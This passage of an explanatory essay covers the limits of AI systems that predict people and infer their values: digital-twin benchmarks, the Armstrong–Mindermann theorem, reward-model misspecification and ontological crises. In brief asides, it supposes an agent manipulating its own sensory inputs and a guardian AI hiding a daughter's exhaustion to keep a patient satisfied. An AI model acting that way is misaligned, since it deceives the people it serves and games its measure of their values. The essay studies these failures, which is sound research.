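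Park and colleagues' economic games fit this explanation. Someone's life story and political views are weak guides to how they will divide money with a stranger, and adding the interview and survey did not improve predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the added data. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The two studies largely agree that personal data helps mainly when it is relevant to the question.

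The right data can also make up for a weaker model. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 27 billion parameters on other participants' interviews and answers to the same survey questions. It reached 75.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The same training with demographics in place of the interviews and surveys reached only 62.2%. Three of the authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns a share of it. Even so, the study's evidence shows that such a product has limits.

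### Predicting how a view will change

Guardians face situations their patients never discussed. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can use a person's known view to predict their view in a new situation. They interviewed more than 120 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (rules about what owners may build where), and after quality checks kept data from 54. The benchmark has 1,742 questions of two types.

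In the first type, a model reads part of someone's interview and infers a view the person already holds, such as whether more reliable technology would raise or lower their support for cameras. In the second, the model predicts the person's views under changed circumstances. For example, it predicts their support, from 1 to 10, if the police kept footage for only two days and checked it only after a problem. It also predicts, on a five-point scale, how much weight the person would then give to reasons such as privacy. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two points for support or one point for reasons.

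The best system predicted people's existing views correctly 77.6% of the time, while people who answered again after 14 days matched their own earlier answers 84.8% of the time. For reactions to changed circumstances, the figures were 68.6% for the best model and 85.7% for people. Always giving the most common answer would score 65.8% on the first task and 58.2% on the second. The best systems therefore closed about 62% of the gap between the most common answer and human consistency for existing views, but only 38% for reactions to change. The human figures come from just 13 people, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

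Models underestimated how often people would change their minds. On the healthcare questions, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person's view would change only 49% of the time, but it got the direction right in 89% of the cases that tested direction. Longer interview transcripts improved inferences about existing views by up to five points, but made less than one point of difference to predictions of change.

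Li and colleagues then changed what GPT-4o knew about each person:

| What GPT-4o received | Existing views | Reactions to change |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| The person's interview on a different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| The person's interview and survey answers on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |

A person's comments on surveillance gave the model almost no help in predicting their views on zoning. Another person's interview on the right topic did not help predict change (39.3%), so GPT-4o was using what the individual had said. Li and colleagues conclude that models match statements within a topic and have not learned how the person reasons. Another possibility is that people do not reason in one consistent way across topics. Nobody checked whether a friend or a skilled interviewer could do better with the same transcript, so the test can't show whether the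 models missed a consistent way of reasoning or there was none to find.

More capable models had no clear advantage in predicting existing views. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 77.2%, while GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, scored 73.4%. GPT-5.1 did better at predicting reactions to change, scoring 67.1% to Qwen's 58.8%. Better reasoning may therefore help more with working out the consequences of a new situation than with picking up what someone has already said. However, participants only reported how they thought their views would change, and their real reactions might differ.

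### What past behaviour leaves open

A better model might close the gap in HugAgent. Bellot, Richens and Everitt ask how much an ideal observer could predict from behaviour alone in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). Their theorems are about AI agents, but the reasoning applies to anything that acts on beliefs about the world.

The assumptions favour the observer. The agent has a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility given those beliefs. The observer can see the utility, a number between 0 and 1, and has unlimited data on the agent's actions and their results. The agent is also *grounded*, meaning it is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer must then predict what the agent will do after something in that environment changes.

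In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the data, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. All of these patients do well on B, and half of them do well on A. The AI must then treat patients who take a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure, so it seems the AI should prefer B.

But the data only covers people who had healthy blood pressure without the drug. The other 60% may differ in ways that affect how the treatments work, and the observer cannot see what the AI believes about them. If the AI believes none of the other 60% would do well on B, it expects 40% of all patients to do well on B; if it believes all of them would, it expects 100%. For A, the range is 20% to 80%. The AI's preference for B over A is the difference between the two expected results, so it can range from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues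 construct two world models that fit every observation equally well, but one leads the AI to choose A and the other leads it to choose B.

This uncertainty shrinks as the new situation becomes more familiar. If p is the share of patients in the data who already had healthy blood pressure, and the success rates stay the same, the AI must expect B to help at least p of all patients and A to help at most p/2 + (1 − p), or 1 − p/2. It is certain to choose B when p is greater than 1 − p/2, which means p exceeds two-thirds. Below that share, past behaviour is compatible with either choice.

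Watching the agent in several different environments also narrows the range. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and the observer does not know how the agent will interpret this, its past behaviour does not rule out any action. The range also widens if the observer sees only a stand-in for the agent's utility. In the medical example, if the AI's own idea of health agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of the cases where a patient is measured as healthy, its preference for B could be as low as −0.64. If nothing links the two, the preference could be as low as −1, the minimum.

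An observer is worse off on every count with a person, because people's values aren't visible, they are often wrong about what their actions will do, and they don't always choose what they think is best. The driver made his only known decision about dialysis while he could still talk and drive. He never made one after a stroke, so p is zero for the situation that matters, and his conduct alone would not narrow the range at all.

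The bounds for the medical example are tight, so no amount of intelligence could narrow them using the same data and assumptions. But they describe what an observer can prove, and a guardian usually has to rely on what is likely. Some of the world models that fit the data may be far-fetched, and an observer who knows how other patients reacted to a stroke, or what reasons the driver gave, can judge some possibilities much more probable than others. A more capable AI could do this better, but it would be relying on assumptions about how much the driver resembles other people, and his past behaviour cannot confirm those assumptions.

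### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson argue that even an observer with full access to a person's brain would get some predictions wrong, because chaotic systems amplify small errors exponentially.

A forecast's error might double every second until it is as large as the quantity being predicted, at which point the forecast is useless. If the first measurement is off by one part in a thousand, this takes about ten seconds, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. With an instrument a thousand times more precise, the forecast lasts about 20 seconds, and another thousandfold improvement extends it to about 30. Each doubling of precision adds only one second. Faster computers don't change this, and quantum uncertainty eventually stops measurements from becoming more precise.

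Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances and non-chaotically in others. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale differences until they affect behaviour, or whether some more orderly level of organisation prevents this. If the brain does amplify them that far, even a superintelligence would sometimes be unable to predict how a person would respond to what it said. Heninger and Johnson point out that this would make people harder to manipulate.

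People who expect AI to learn human values can accept all of this, because a person's values may stay much the same from year to year even if nobody can predict what that person will do on a particular day. Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaires psychologists widely use to measure values, defines them as goals that hold across situations and guide a person's life.

Repeated surveys support this reply. After two weeks, participants in Park and colleagues' study repeated their answers to four out of five questions, and their choices in the economic games correlated at 0.90 with their earlier ones. Neurons fire many times a second, so if chaos in the brain regularly scrambled attitudes, people could not repeat their answers two weeks later. Whatever produces these answers must be fairly resistant to small disturbances. Chaos might have contributed to the answers that changed, but so might careless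 reading or a real change of mind.

The comparison with climate has limits. Heninger and Johnson note that some chaotic systems have several stable patterns and can end up in any of them depending on how they start, while in others the long-run statistics drift unpredictably. Similarly, a chance meeting or an illness could move someone from one settled outlook to another. Even when a person's values are stable, a particular decision can be unpredictable. A patient who values both independence and more time with a grandchild may be so evenly torn over dialysis that a bad night's sleep decides it, and a guardian who knew both values perfectly might still be unable to predict the answer.

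For most of what a guardian needs to know, though, missing data limits prediction more than chaos does. Even on ordinary survey questions, current twins predict people's answers much less accurately than people repeat them when asked again. Chaos cannot explain that gap, because the people themselves answer consistently.

### Recognising oneself in a model's account

People who can still speak can also test a model of their values by looking at it and saying whether it is right. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat for about a month with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed Day to talk like a curious friend, and the instructions did not mention values. They then used the chats to map each person's concerns, write answers in the person's voice and fill in Schwartz's 57-question survey of values on the person's behalf. In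 a long interview, participants examined the results and compared them with their own survey answers.

Afterwards, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI can understand human values, but only seven agreed that it can have them. The 13 include any who already thought so before the study.

A blind test within the study is better evidence than this overall verdict. Participants rated four unlabelled answers to the same question from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). On personal questions they had written themselves, such as what love means to them, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, compared with 3.70 for answers based on no particular person and 2.27 for answers written for someone with the opposite values. So participants were not simply accepting whatever the AI produced. Answers based only on 19 scores from the person's own survey did almost as well as the chat-based ones,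 at 4.62, which suggests that a broad outline of someone's values is enough to produce answers they recognise.

That is a reason for caution, because people readily recognise themselves in broad descriptions. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality assessment, told them it was individual, and found that they rated it as highly accurate. The opposite-values answers in Yun and colleagues' study rule out the crudest form of this effect, but an answer can fit a person better than its opposite and still fit thousands of other people equally well. A stricter test would also include answers written for other participants with similar values.

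The AI's survey answers only moderately matched the participants' own. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.58 for the values, with 63.6% of answers within one point on the six-point scale. But a model that always answered 4 would also be within one point whenever the person had chosen 3, 4 or 5. When participants compared charts of the two sets of answers without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one from their own survey and five preferred the AI's.

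Those five cases show why recognition is hard to interpret. One participant realised that she had misread some survey questions which the AI had read correctly. Another, who is Korean, said she habitually chose answers in the middle of the scale because of the norms she grew up with. In such cases, the AI's account may have been more accurate than the survey, and the person's recognition of it is evidence that it was. But some participants found the AI's reasoning so persuasive that they changed their view of themselves on the spot, and several noticed themselves doing it. Their agreement may show only that the AI was convincing. Yun and colleagues therefore treat all the participants' judgements as evidence of how the AI's account seemed to them, not of whether it was correct.

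When a person rejects an AI's account of them, the response is easier to interpret than when they accept it. A participant who says that the AI overrated the importance of her job because she mostly talked about work has identified a real gap in its data. An account that someone accepts fits their picture of themselves, but that picture may be wrong and may not predict what they will do under pressure. A better check would be to have the AI record its predictions before the person makes a series of real choices, including some in unfamiliar circumstances. The driver cannot correct the guardian's account of him or make the choices that would test it.

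## Why predicting a person perfectly does not reveal what they value

Better data and models would correct many of the errors that digital twins now make. But even if an AI could predict everything a person would do or say, those predictions might not show how to help that person.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a "smart" pantry that watches what its owner eats, learns her preferences and keeps the kitchen stocked. If she eats cake every night, a pantry that only predicts eating will order more cake. But she may also say every morning that she wishes she could stop. The pantry can predict both equally well, but something else has to determine which one it acts on. Existing recommender systems, another of the paper's examples, have the same problem. They predict clicks, although their builders hope to identify preferences, and people can click mindlessly.

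In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; final version 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an AI cannot infer a person's values from their behaviour, however hard it reasons, unless it starts with some assumption about how those values lead to actions.

### The theorem

A *policy*, written π, gives the action a person takes in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI has perfect knowledge of the person's policy and of how the environment works, so it can learn nothing more from observation. The observer in Bellot and colleagues' work knew less and had to guess what an agent would do in new circumstances.

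The AI then tries to split the policy π into a reward function R and a planner p. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner produces exactly the observed behaviour when given that reward function. The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p makes the pair compatible. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Then p(R) = π for every R, so even a complete record of someone's behaviour rules out no reward function.

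Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves a person's preferences unchanged, so nobody needs to know the scale. An observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. But this doesn't work if the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, however many environments they watch.

The possible cost is large. *Regret* is the reward an AI fails to obtain for the person. If V(q, R) is the total reward expected from the AI's policy q, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could achieve, then Reg(q, R) = V*(R) − V(q, R). Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017:

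max over R of Reg(q, R) ≥ ½ × max over q′ and R of Reg(q′, R)

Whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the worst regret possible under some reward function that fits all the evidence. Some reward function has the widest gap, M, between its best and worst policies. If the AI's policy falls short of the best by x under that function, it beats the worst by M − x. Reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy the best, so the AI's regret becomes M − x. Either x or M − x must be at least M/2, and the person's behaviour is compatible with both reward functions.

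Suppose cake in the pantry is worth either +1 or −1 a night to the owner, and an empty shelf is worth the opposite. Stocking cake every night could fall short of the best choice by 2 a night. Stocking it on alternate nights falls short by an average of 1 a night in either case, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case shortfall.

### Four explanations of the cake

The table gives four pairs that fit the owner's behaviour. Each reward function has a number for eating cake, for skipping it, for complaining about the habit and for keeping quiet.

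| Explanation | Eat / skip | Complain / keep quiet | Planner | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Takes the action with the higher number | More cake |
| Weak-willed health-seeker | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | Takes the higher number, but cravings win when cake is in reach | No cake in the house |
| Anti-rational cake-hater | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Takes the action with the lower number | No cake in the house |
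| No values | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Eats cake and complains, whatever the numbers | Nothing |

The cake-lover complains because she enjoys the sympathy, and the health-seeker complains because she means it. The cake-hater dislikes both cake and complaining, but always does what she likes least.

Observing more of her behaviour would not show which explanation is right. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) notes that people sometimes pay to remove some of their own options, and most observers would take this as a sign of weak will. If the owner paid a friend to lock her cake away, the health-seeker explanation would seem much more likely. But a cake-lover who also enjoys paying friends to lock things away would do the same, so that reward function, though strange, also fits everything she does.

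### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Some of the worst explanations are among the simplest by this measure.

They call these explanations degenerate, and three of them are in the table. The first has a reward of zero for everything and a planner that contains the policy. The second gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks whatever has the highest reward. In the table, this is the rational cake-lover, who looks like an ordinary woman with a sweet tooth. Applied to her whole life, the same explanation would mean that she values every typo she makes and every train she misses, because she does those things too. The third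 reverses the second, so that she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

Any program that outputs a compatible pair (p, R) can be extended to output the policy π by applying p to R. The policy is therefore at most a few symbols more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Each degenerate pair is only a few symbols more complex than the policy, so it is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair: K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c, where K is complexity and c is a small constant.

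Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a person's values from their opposite. If a planner p turns a reward function R into behaviour π, then the planner −p, defined by −p(R) = p(−R), turns −R into the same behaviour, because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Reversing both the planner and the reward function therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. An engineer might describe a person as minimising costs, while an economist might describe the same person as maximising benefits, and neither description is simpler. The sign starts to matter when an AI tries to maximise the reward function it has inferred.

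Excluding these pairs by hand is easy, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that others can take their place, such as a pair that combines two degenerate ones, using one in half of all situations and the other in the rest. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help much either, because a planner that contains the policy runs about as fast as the policy does.

Parts of the argument are only semi-formal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right pair is the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number are short, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition. They also only conjecture that the pair most people would endorse is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is that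 a full account of someone's values has to include the size of each bias, which the degenerate pairs leave out. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Critics reply that this shows only that the right pair is complex, which is unsurprising because human behaviour is complex too. The right pair could still be the shortest description of that behaviour. The shortest description of every move the chess engine Stockfish would make is probably Stockfish itself, which contains a way of scoring positions and a search for good ones. The same might be true of people if brains have goals and a process that pursues them. Critics also say that the argument proves too much, because it would apply to physics as well. Physicists explain events by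 laws and initial conditions, and a degenerate theory could instead start from an empty universe and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, yet preferring simpler theories seems to work well enough in physics.

The conjecture is therefore open to doubt, but the rest of the argument still holds. A physicist who could predict every event, including what would have happened under other conditions, would have little left to discover, but an AI that can predict a person's every action still has to decide which actions were mistakes. Even if the right pair had the shortest description by a few symbols, that margin would depend on the language chosen for the descriptions. The shortest description of a real brain might also have dozens of interacting parts, none of which is obviously the person's values.

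### Speech, brains and evolution

The owner's statement that she wants to stop does not settle the question, because her policy includes everything she would say, and all four explanations account for it. Taking her word for it assumes that she is more honest, or thinks more clearly, when she talks than when she eats. This assumption is normative because it counts the eating as the mistake. It is often reasonable, but people also say things to please a doctor or to end an argument. The driver who told his daughter that he did not want to be a burden may have been stating his deepest concern, or being polite.

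Inferring values from people's ratings of an AI's work requires similar assumptions. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a person who approves a piece of code without noticing a security flaw. Taken at face value, the approval suggests that the person does not mind the flaw. An AI that knows what the person believed about the code can sometimes infer their actual values from the mistaken rating. But those beliefs are part of the planner, which the AI was trying to find.

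Brain data is different, because the theorem covers only what a person does, not the process behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let him beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, matching his bet. She may want his money and think she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think his confidence means he will win, and hope to flatter him by losing. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

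Someone who could read Alice's thoughts as a computer program might find that she estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were above half, or that she estimated them from Bob's behaviour and called because they were below half. This evidence could distinguish between two explanations that both fit her call. But it helps only if the observer has correctly identified which part of the program represents her chance of winning, and neurons have no labels. A brain scan might show that the cake-eater's craving and her wish to be healthy come from different circuits, but an observer would still have to decide which circuit reflects what she values.

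Sugar was scarce and useful to her ancestors, which explains her craving but doesn't mean she should give in to it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider redefining human biases as behaviour that was sensible in the environment where people evolved, but object that this treats evolution's "goals" as human ones. People who use contraception, for example, have goals other than leaving as many descendants as possible.

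A related proposal does not rely on evolution. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends assuming that people are *resource-rational*, meaning that they make good use of limited time and brainpower. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. The paper suggests that this assumption may avoid the theorem's ambiguity by limiting which planners an AI will consider. It would exclude the cake-hater who always picks the worst option and the woman with no values. It also gives more weight to decisions that people think about for longer, which favours the regret in the morning over the choice to eat cake in the evening. These assumptions are sensible, but they are normative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that part of the approach's appeal is normative, because it tries to make sense of people as rational creatures.

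Researchers can also skip the planner and train a model on examples with known answers. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on behaviour paired with the reward function behind it, so that it learns to infer the reward function directly from behaviour. They prove that, with enough data, this does as well as any method could, however irrational the behaviour. But the behaviour must be of the same kind in training and in use, and someone must supply the reward functions. In their robotics tasks, the goals were known. Researchers could also give people a goal, such as winning a game, and study their mistakes. But nobody has a set of human lives labelled with what each person truly valued, and mistakes in a game may be a poor guide to mistakes about cake or dialysis.

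### Learning the assumptions from human writing

People routinely judge one another's motives and mistakes, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Novels, advice columns and court rulings contain many of these judgments, for example that a man is fooling himself or that a woman gave in to temptation. A language model that learns to predict this text learns which actions people would call mistakes.

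This does not refute the theorem, because writing is also behaviour and any values could explain it. But if an AI's designers decide to trust people's shared judgement, they have supplied the missing assumption, and most of what remains is prediction. More data and better reasoning can then help a great deal. A model trained on millions of cases could learn when people treat a craving as a lapse and when they treat it as a harmless pleasure.

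An early test of computer-based inference, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), also used human judgement as its standard. Owain Evans and colleagues built a model that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and lack of self-control together from their movements around a simple grid. The same few actions often fitted several sets of preferences, and the model's answers then covered the range of explanations that human observers gave.

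But shared assumptions can be wrong. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models and people both overestimate how rational others are. This error would make a model too quick to conclude that the owner of the pantry loves cake. Training on more human judgements would not correct it, because nearly everyone makes the same error.

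Where people disagree about which choices are rational, there is no shared assumption for an AI to learn. The Allais paradox is an example. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Within each pair, the two options share an 89% chance of the same outcome. Without that shared part, both pairs offer the same choice, so standard decision theory treats this combination of preferences as a mistake. Others think it reasonable to give up some expected money for certainty. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the paradox in 1974, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1984 study in which Americans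 and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

A sufficiently capable model could predict these disagreements exactly. It might forecast that 60% of people would call the driver's fear of needles a mistake that should be overruled, and that 40% would call it part of who he was. We could follow the majority, his own culture or what he would have said himself, and the forecast would not establish which to follow. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dilemma in economics. Leaving people to their choices respects their differences but does little to correct their mistakes, while nudging everyone in one direction requires an assumption about what is good for all of them.

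Models may also distinguish beliefs from preferences in their own behaviour, without anyone having chosen where to draw the line. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. On tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people. On tasks about beliefs, they often gave the rational answer instead. This resembles a common view among economists that people can be wrong about facts and probabilities, but that their tastes are not open to correction. A model that treated its users this way would correct a patient's false belief about dialysis but would not try to change the patient's fear of needles.

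### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers choose a planner and use it to infer values from behavior. The most common choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an option c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)). U(c) is the option's expected value to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option.

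Developers use a version of this formula when they train chatbots on human comparisons. In this version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the rewards the model assigns to the answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that every method of learning rewards contains some model of the human who produced the data. Even direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, uses this formula.

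The formula allows for random slips but not systematic ones. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from the formula before the conclusions go wrong. As Schwarzer and colleagues summarise the result, the formula reliably identifies the best course of action only for people who take the best action more often than any other. If the cake-eater's real aim is health but she gives in every night, she does not meet this condition, and a Boltzmann model would represent her as someone who loves cake.

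Some errors in the planner are harmless. If the owner eats cake on 88% of nights, the formula implies that β times the difference in value between cake and no cake is about 2. An observer who sets β at 1 infers a difference of 2, and one who sets it at 2 infers a difference of 1, but both conclude that she prefers cake.

Other errors can badly distort an estimate of what a person values even when they are tiny. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that an observer who is wrong by any amount about how strongly a person discounts the future cannot guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one. The proof covers all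 the standard planners.

For example, suppose the observer thinks the person values a reward one step away at 0.99 of a reward now. The observer will then treat a reward function that ignores the kitchen as equivalent to one that gives 990 for entering it and subtracts 1,000 for leaving one step later, because 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.98, the later penalty is worth only 980 on entry, so the second function adds a bonus of 10 for every visit to the kitchen. That bonus could outweigh everything else the person cares about, and increasing the reward and penalty in proportion makes it as large as one likes.

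Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors about how the person's actions affect the world. A reward function can assign a very large reward to one outcome of an action and a very large penalty to another, so that the two cancel only at exactly the odds the observer assumed. Rachel Freedman and colleagues, whose earlier work they cite, found that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic. An observer who assumed the driver knew about home dialysis would conclude that he had rejected it, when he may never have heard of it.

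Near-perfect prediction does not reveal a person's values either. Skalse and Abate show that almost opposite reward functions can produce almost identical policies for any planner in which small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a person who values cake at 0.001 more than no cake will choose it 50.025% of the time, while a person with the opposite preference will choose it 49.975% of the time. An observer would need about 15 million choices to tell them apart reliably.

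Behaviour determines only β times the difference in value, so an observer cannot distinguish a weak preference from a strong one that the person pursues very badly. What someone prefers can therefore matter even when they seem nearly indifferent. For example, a confused patient who answers almost at random may still care a great deal about the outcome.

These results describe the worst case because they allow almost any reward function, including one with a pointless reward attached to the kitchen. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true one is still included, and that a probabilistic version of their analysis might be less strict. Real systems do make such restrictions, and many infer useful goals in narrow tasks. But the results show that a nearly correct planner does not always give nearly correct values.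 Better reasoning and more data can improve a model of human error, but the AI's estimate of people's values could still be the last thing to become accurate.

### If values are not a reward function

The theorem assumes that a person has a reward function. Most alignment research makes a similar assumption. In the review by Smart and colleagues, 87% of papers used utility maximisation and 90% treated values as measurable. The 87% figure partly reflects how the papers were chosen. They all came from a search for work citing four influential papers, most of which are about training models on human feedback, a method that maximises a learned reward by design.

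Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that reward functions cannot represent everything people value. A reward that depends only on the present situation and action cannot easily represent the value of keeping a promise, which depends on what someone said earlier. This objection weakens Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem only slightly, because they allow each situation to include the whole history that led to it.

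A harder problem is that some values may have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may neither prefer one option nor find them equal. If the options were equal, adding a hundred dollars to one would decide the choice, and it probably would not. A reward function has to score one option higher or score both the same, so it cannot represent this state of mind.

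They also think that preferences come from something more basic. In their account, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as health, pleasure or loyalty, then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as possible, and finally decides. A preference is the outcome of this weighing and leaves out the reasons behind it. An AI that learned only the outcomes would have trouble predicting which new options the person would endorse.

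The theorem's central point also holds for richer descriptions of value, because its proof does not require R to be numerical. If R is a partial ranking, a list of principles or a page of prose, a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour is still compatible with that behaviour. More expressive descriptions can make the ambiguity worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that if a person buys ten apples and then two oranges, a utility function over whole histories could assign 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to every other. The regret bound, however, does depend on numbers, because if two outcomes cannot be compared, there may be no way to say how much the person lost by getting one instead of the other.

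The objection also implies that there may be no true reward function for an AI to identify, although the theorem suggests one is hidden behind the behaviour. The cake-eater may care about both pleasure and her health without ever having settled how much of one is worth how much of the other. Then the rational cake-lover and the weak-willed health-seeker are both wrong descriptions of her, and an AI that stocked her pantry according to either would be making that trade-off for her.

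Smart and colleagues look further outside the individual, drawing on the anthropologist David Graeber, who described value as the importance people see in their own actions, in forms that their society recognises. Eating a slice of cake might be a lapse on a Tuesday night but an obligation at a grandchild's birthday party. On this view, a record of one person's choices omits much of the relevant evidence, and a system would also need to understand the customs surrounding those choices. It would still need a normative assumption, because people follow some customs gladly and others under pressure, and the two can look the same from the outside.

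Representing the driver's values separately helps the guardian in practice, even though it does not remove the ambiguity. A single score for dialysis would not show whether his fear of needles, his wish not to be a burden or his hope for more time had decided the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour formats that can leave some options unranked. A guardian built that way could list several things he cared about and mark how he would have weighed them as unknown.

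## When the agent and the person use different concepts

People value things as they conceive them, so a list of what the driver cared about would be in his own terms. He did not want to be "a burden", and the guardian has to find out what in his daughter's life that word refers to. A more capable guardian might forecast her next few years far better than he could, from her sleep, her bank balance and the traffic on the road to the clinic, yet have nothing in its model that corresponds to a burden. Someone may also care about a friendship, or about the tree they planted when their child was born, and a description of the world can be accurate without mentioning either.

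Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone does not determine a person's reward function. But even if the guardian knew the driver's reward function exactly, it would have to translate the function into its own concepts before acting on it, because the function assigns values to situations as the driver describes them.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent's *ontology* is the set of states and objects it uses to describe its world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

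In his worked example, an agent believes that a corridor has four squares, A to D. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so D has a utility of 1 and the other squares 0. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc looks for a function φ that maps each new state to probabilities over the old ones. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states t it might correspond to, weighted by φ: U₁(s) = Σ φ(t|s) × U₀(t). To find φ, he pairs it with a second function from the old states to the new, and searches for the pair that best reproduces each model's predictions from the other model. The second row of the table gives his result, with probabilities rounded. The last row applies the same φ to a different goal, standing on C.

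| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square | A | B | B or C, half each | C | D |
| Utility if the goal was D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal still applies because both models have a right end. The goal of standing on C is harder to carry over. In the old corridor, C was both the third square from the left and one step from the right end, so the agent never had to choose between those descriptions. In the new corridor, they describe different squares. The method favours square 4, but nothing in the original utility function shows that this matches the agent's goal.

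De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. An agent could avoid the crisis if its goals concerned only its own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it adopts. He rejects this because designers want changes in the world, and an agent with such goals may manipulate its inputs instead.

### Values about things that may not exist

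People have the same difficulty, because they can't directly see most of what they care about. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes this in terms of *latent variables*, which a model infers rather than observes. For example, a person infers happiness from a smile, and wants the other person to be happy, not just to look it. People's values are therefore functions of variables in their own models of the world. If the guardian learned what the driver meant by a burden from how upset he became, it could satisfy him by hiding his daughter's exhaustion from him.

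Some latent variables match something real. Wentworth thinks that even an alien could pick out trees, because examining one tree helps to predict others. Other variables may match nothing, as in his example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that plans with that person's model of the world will make wrong predictions, but the AI's own model doesn't contain the ghosts the person cares about.

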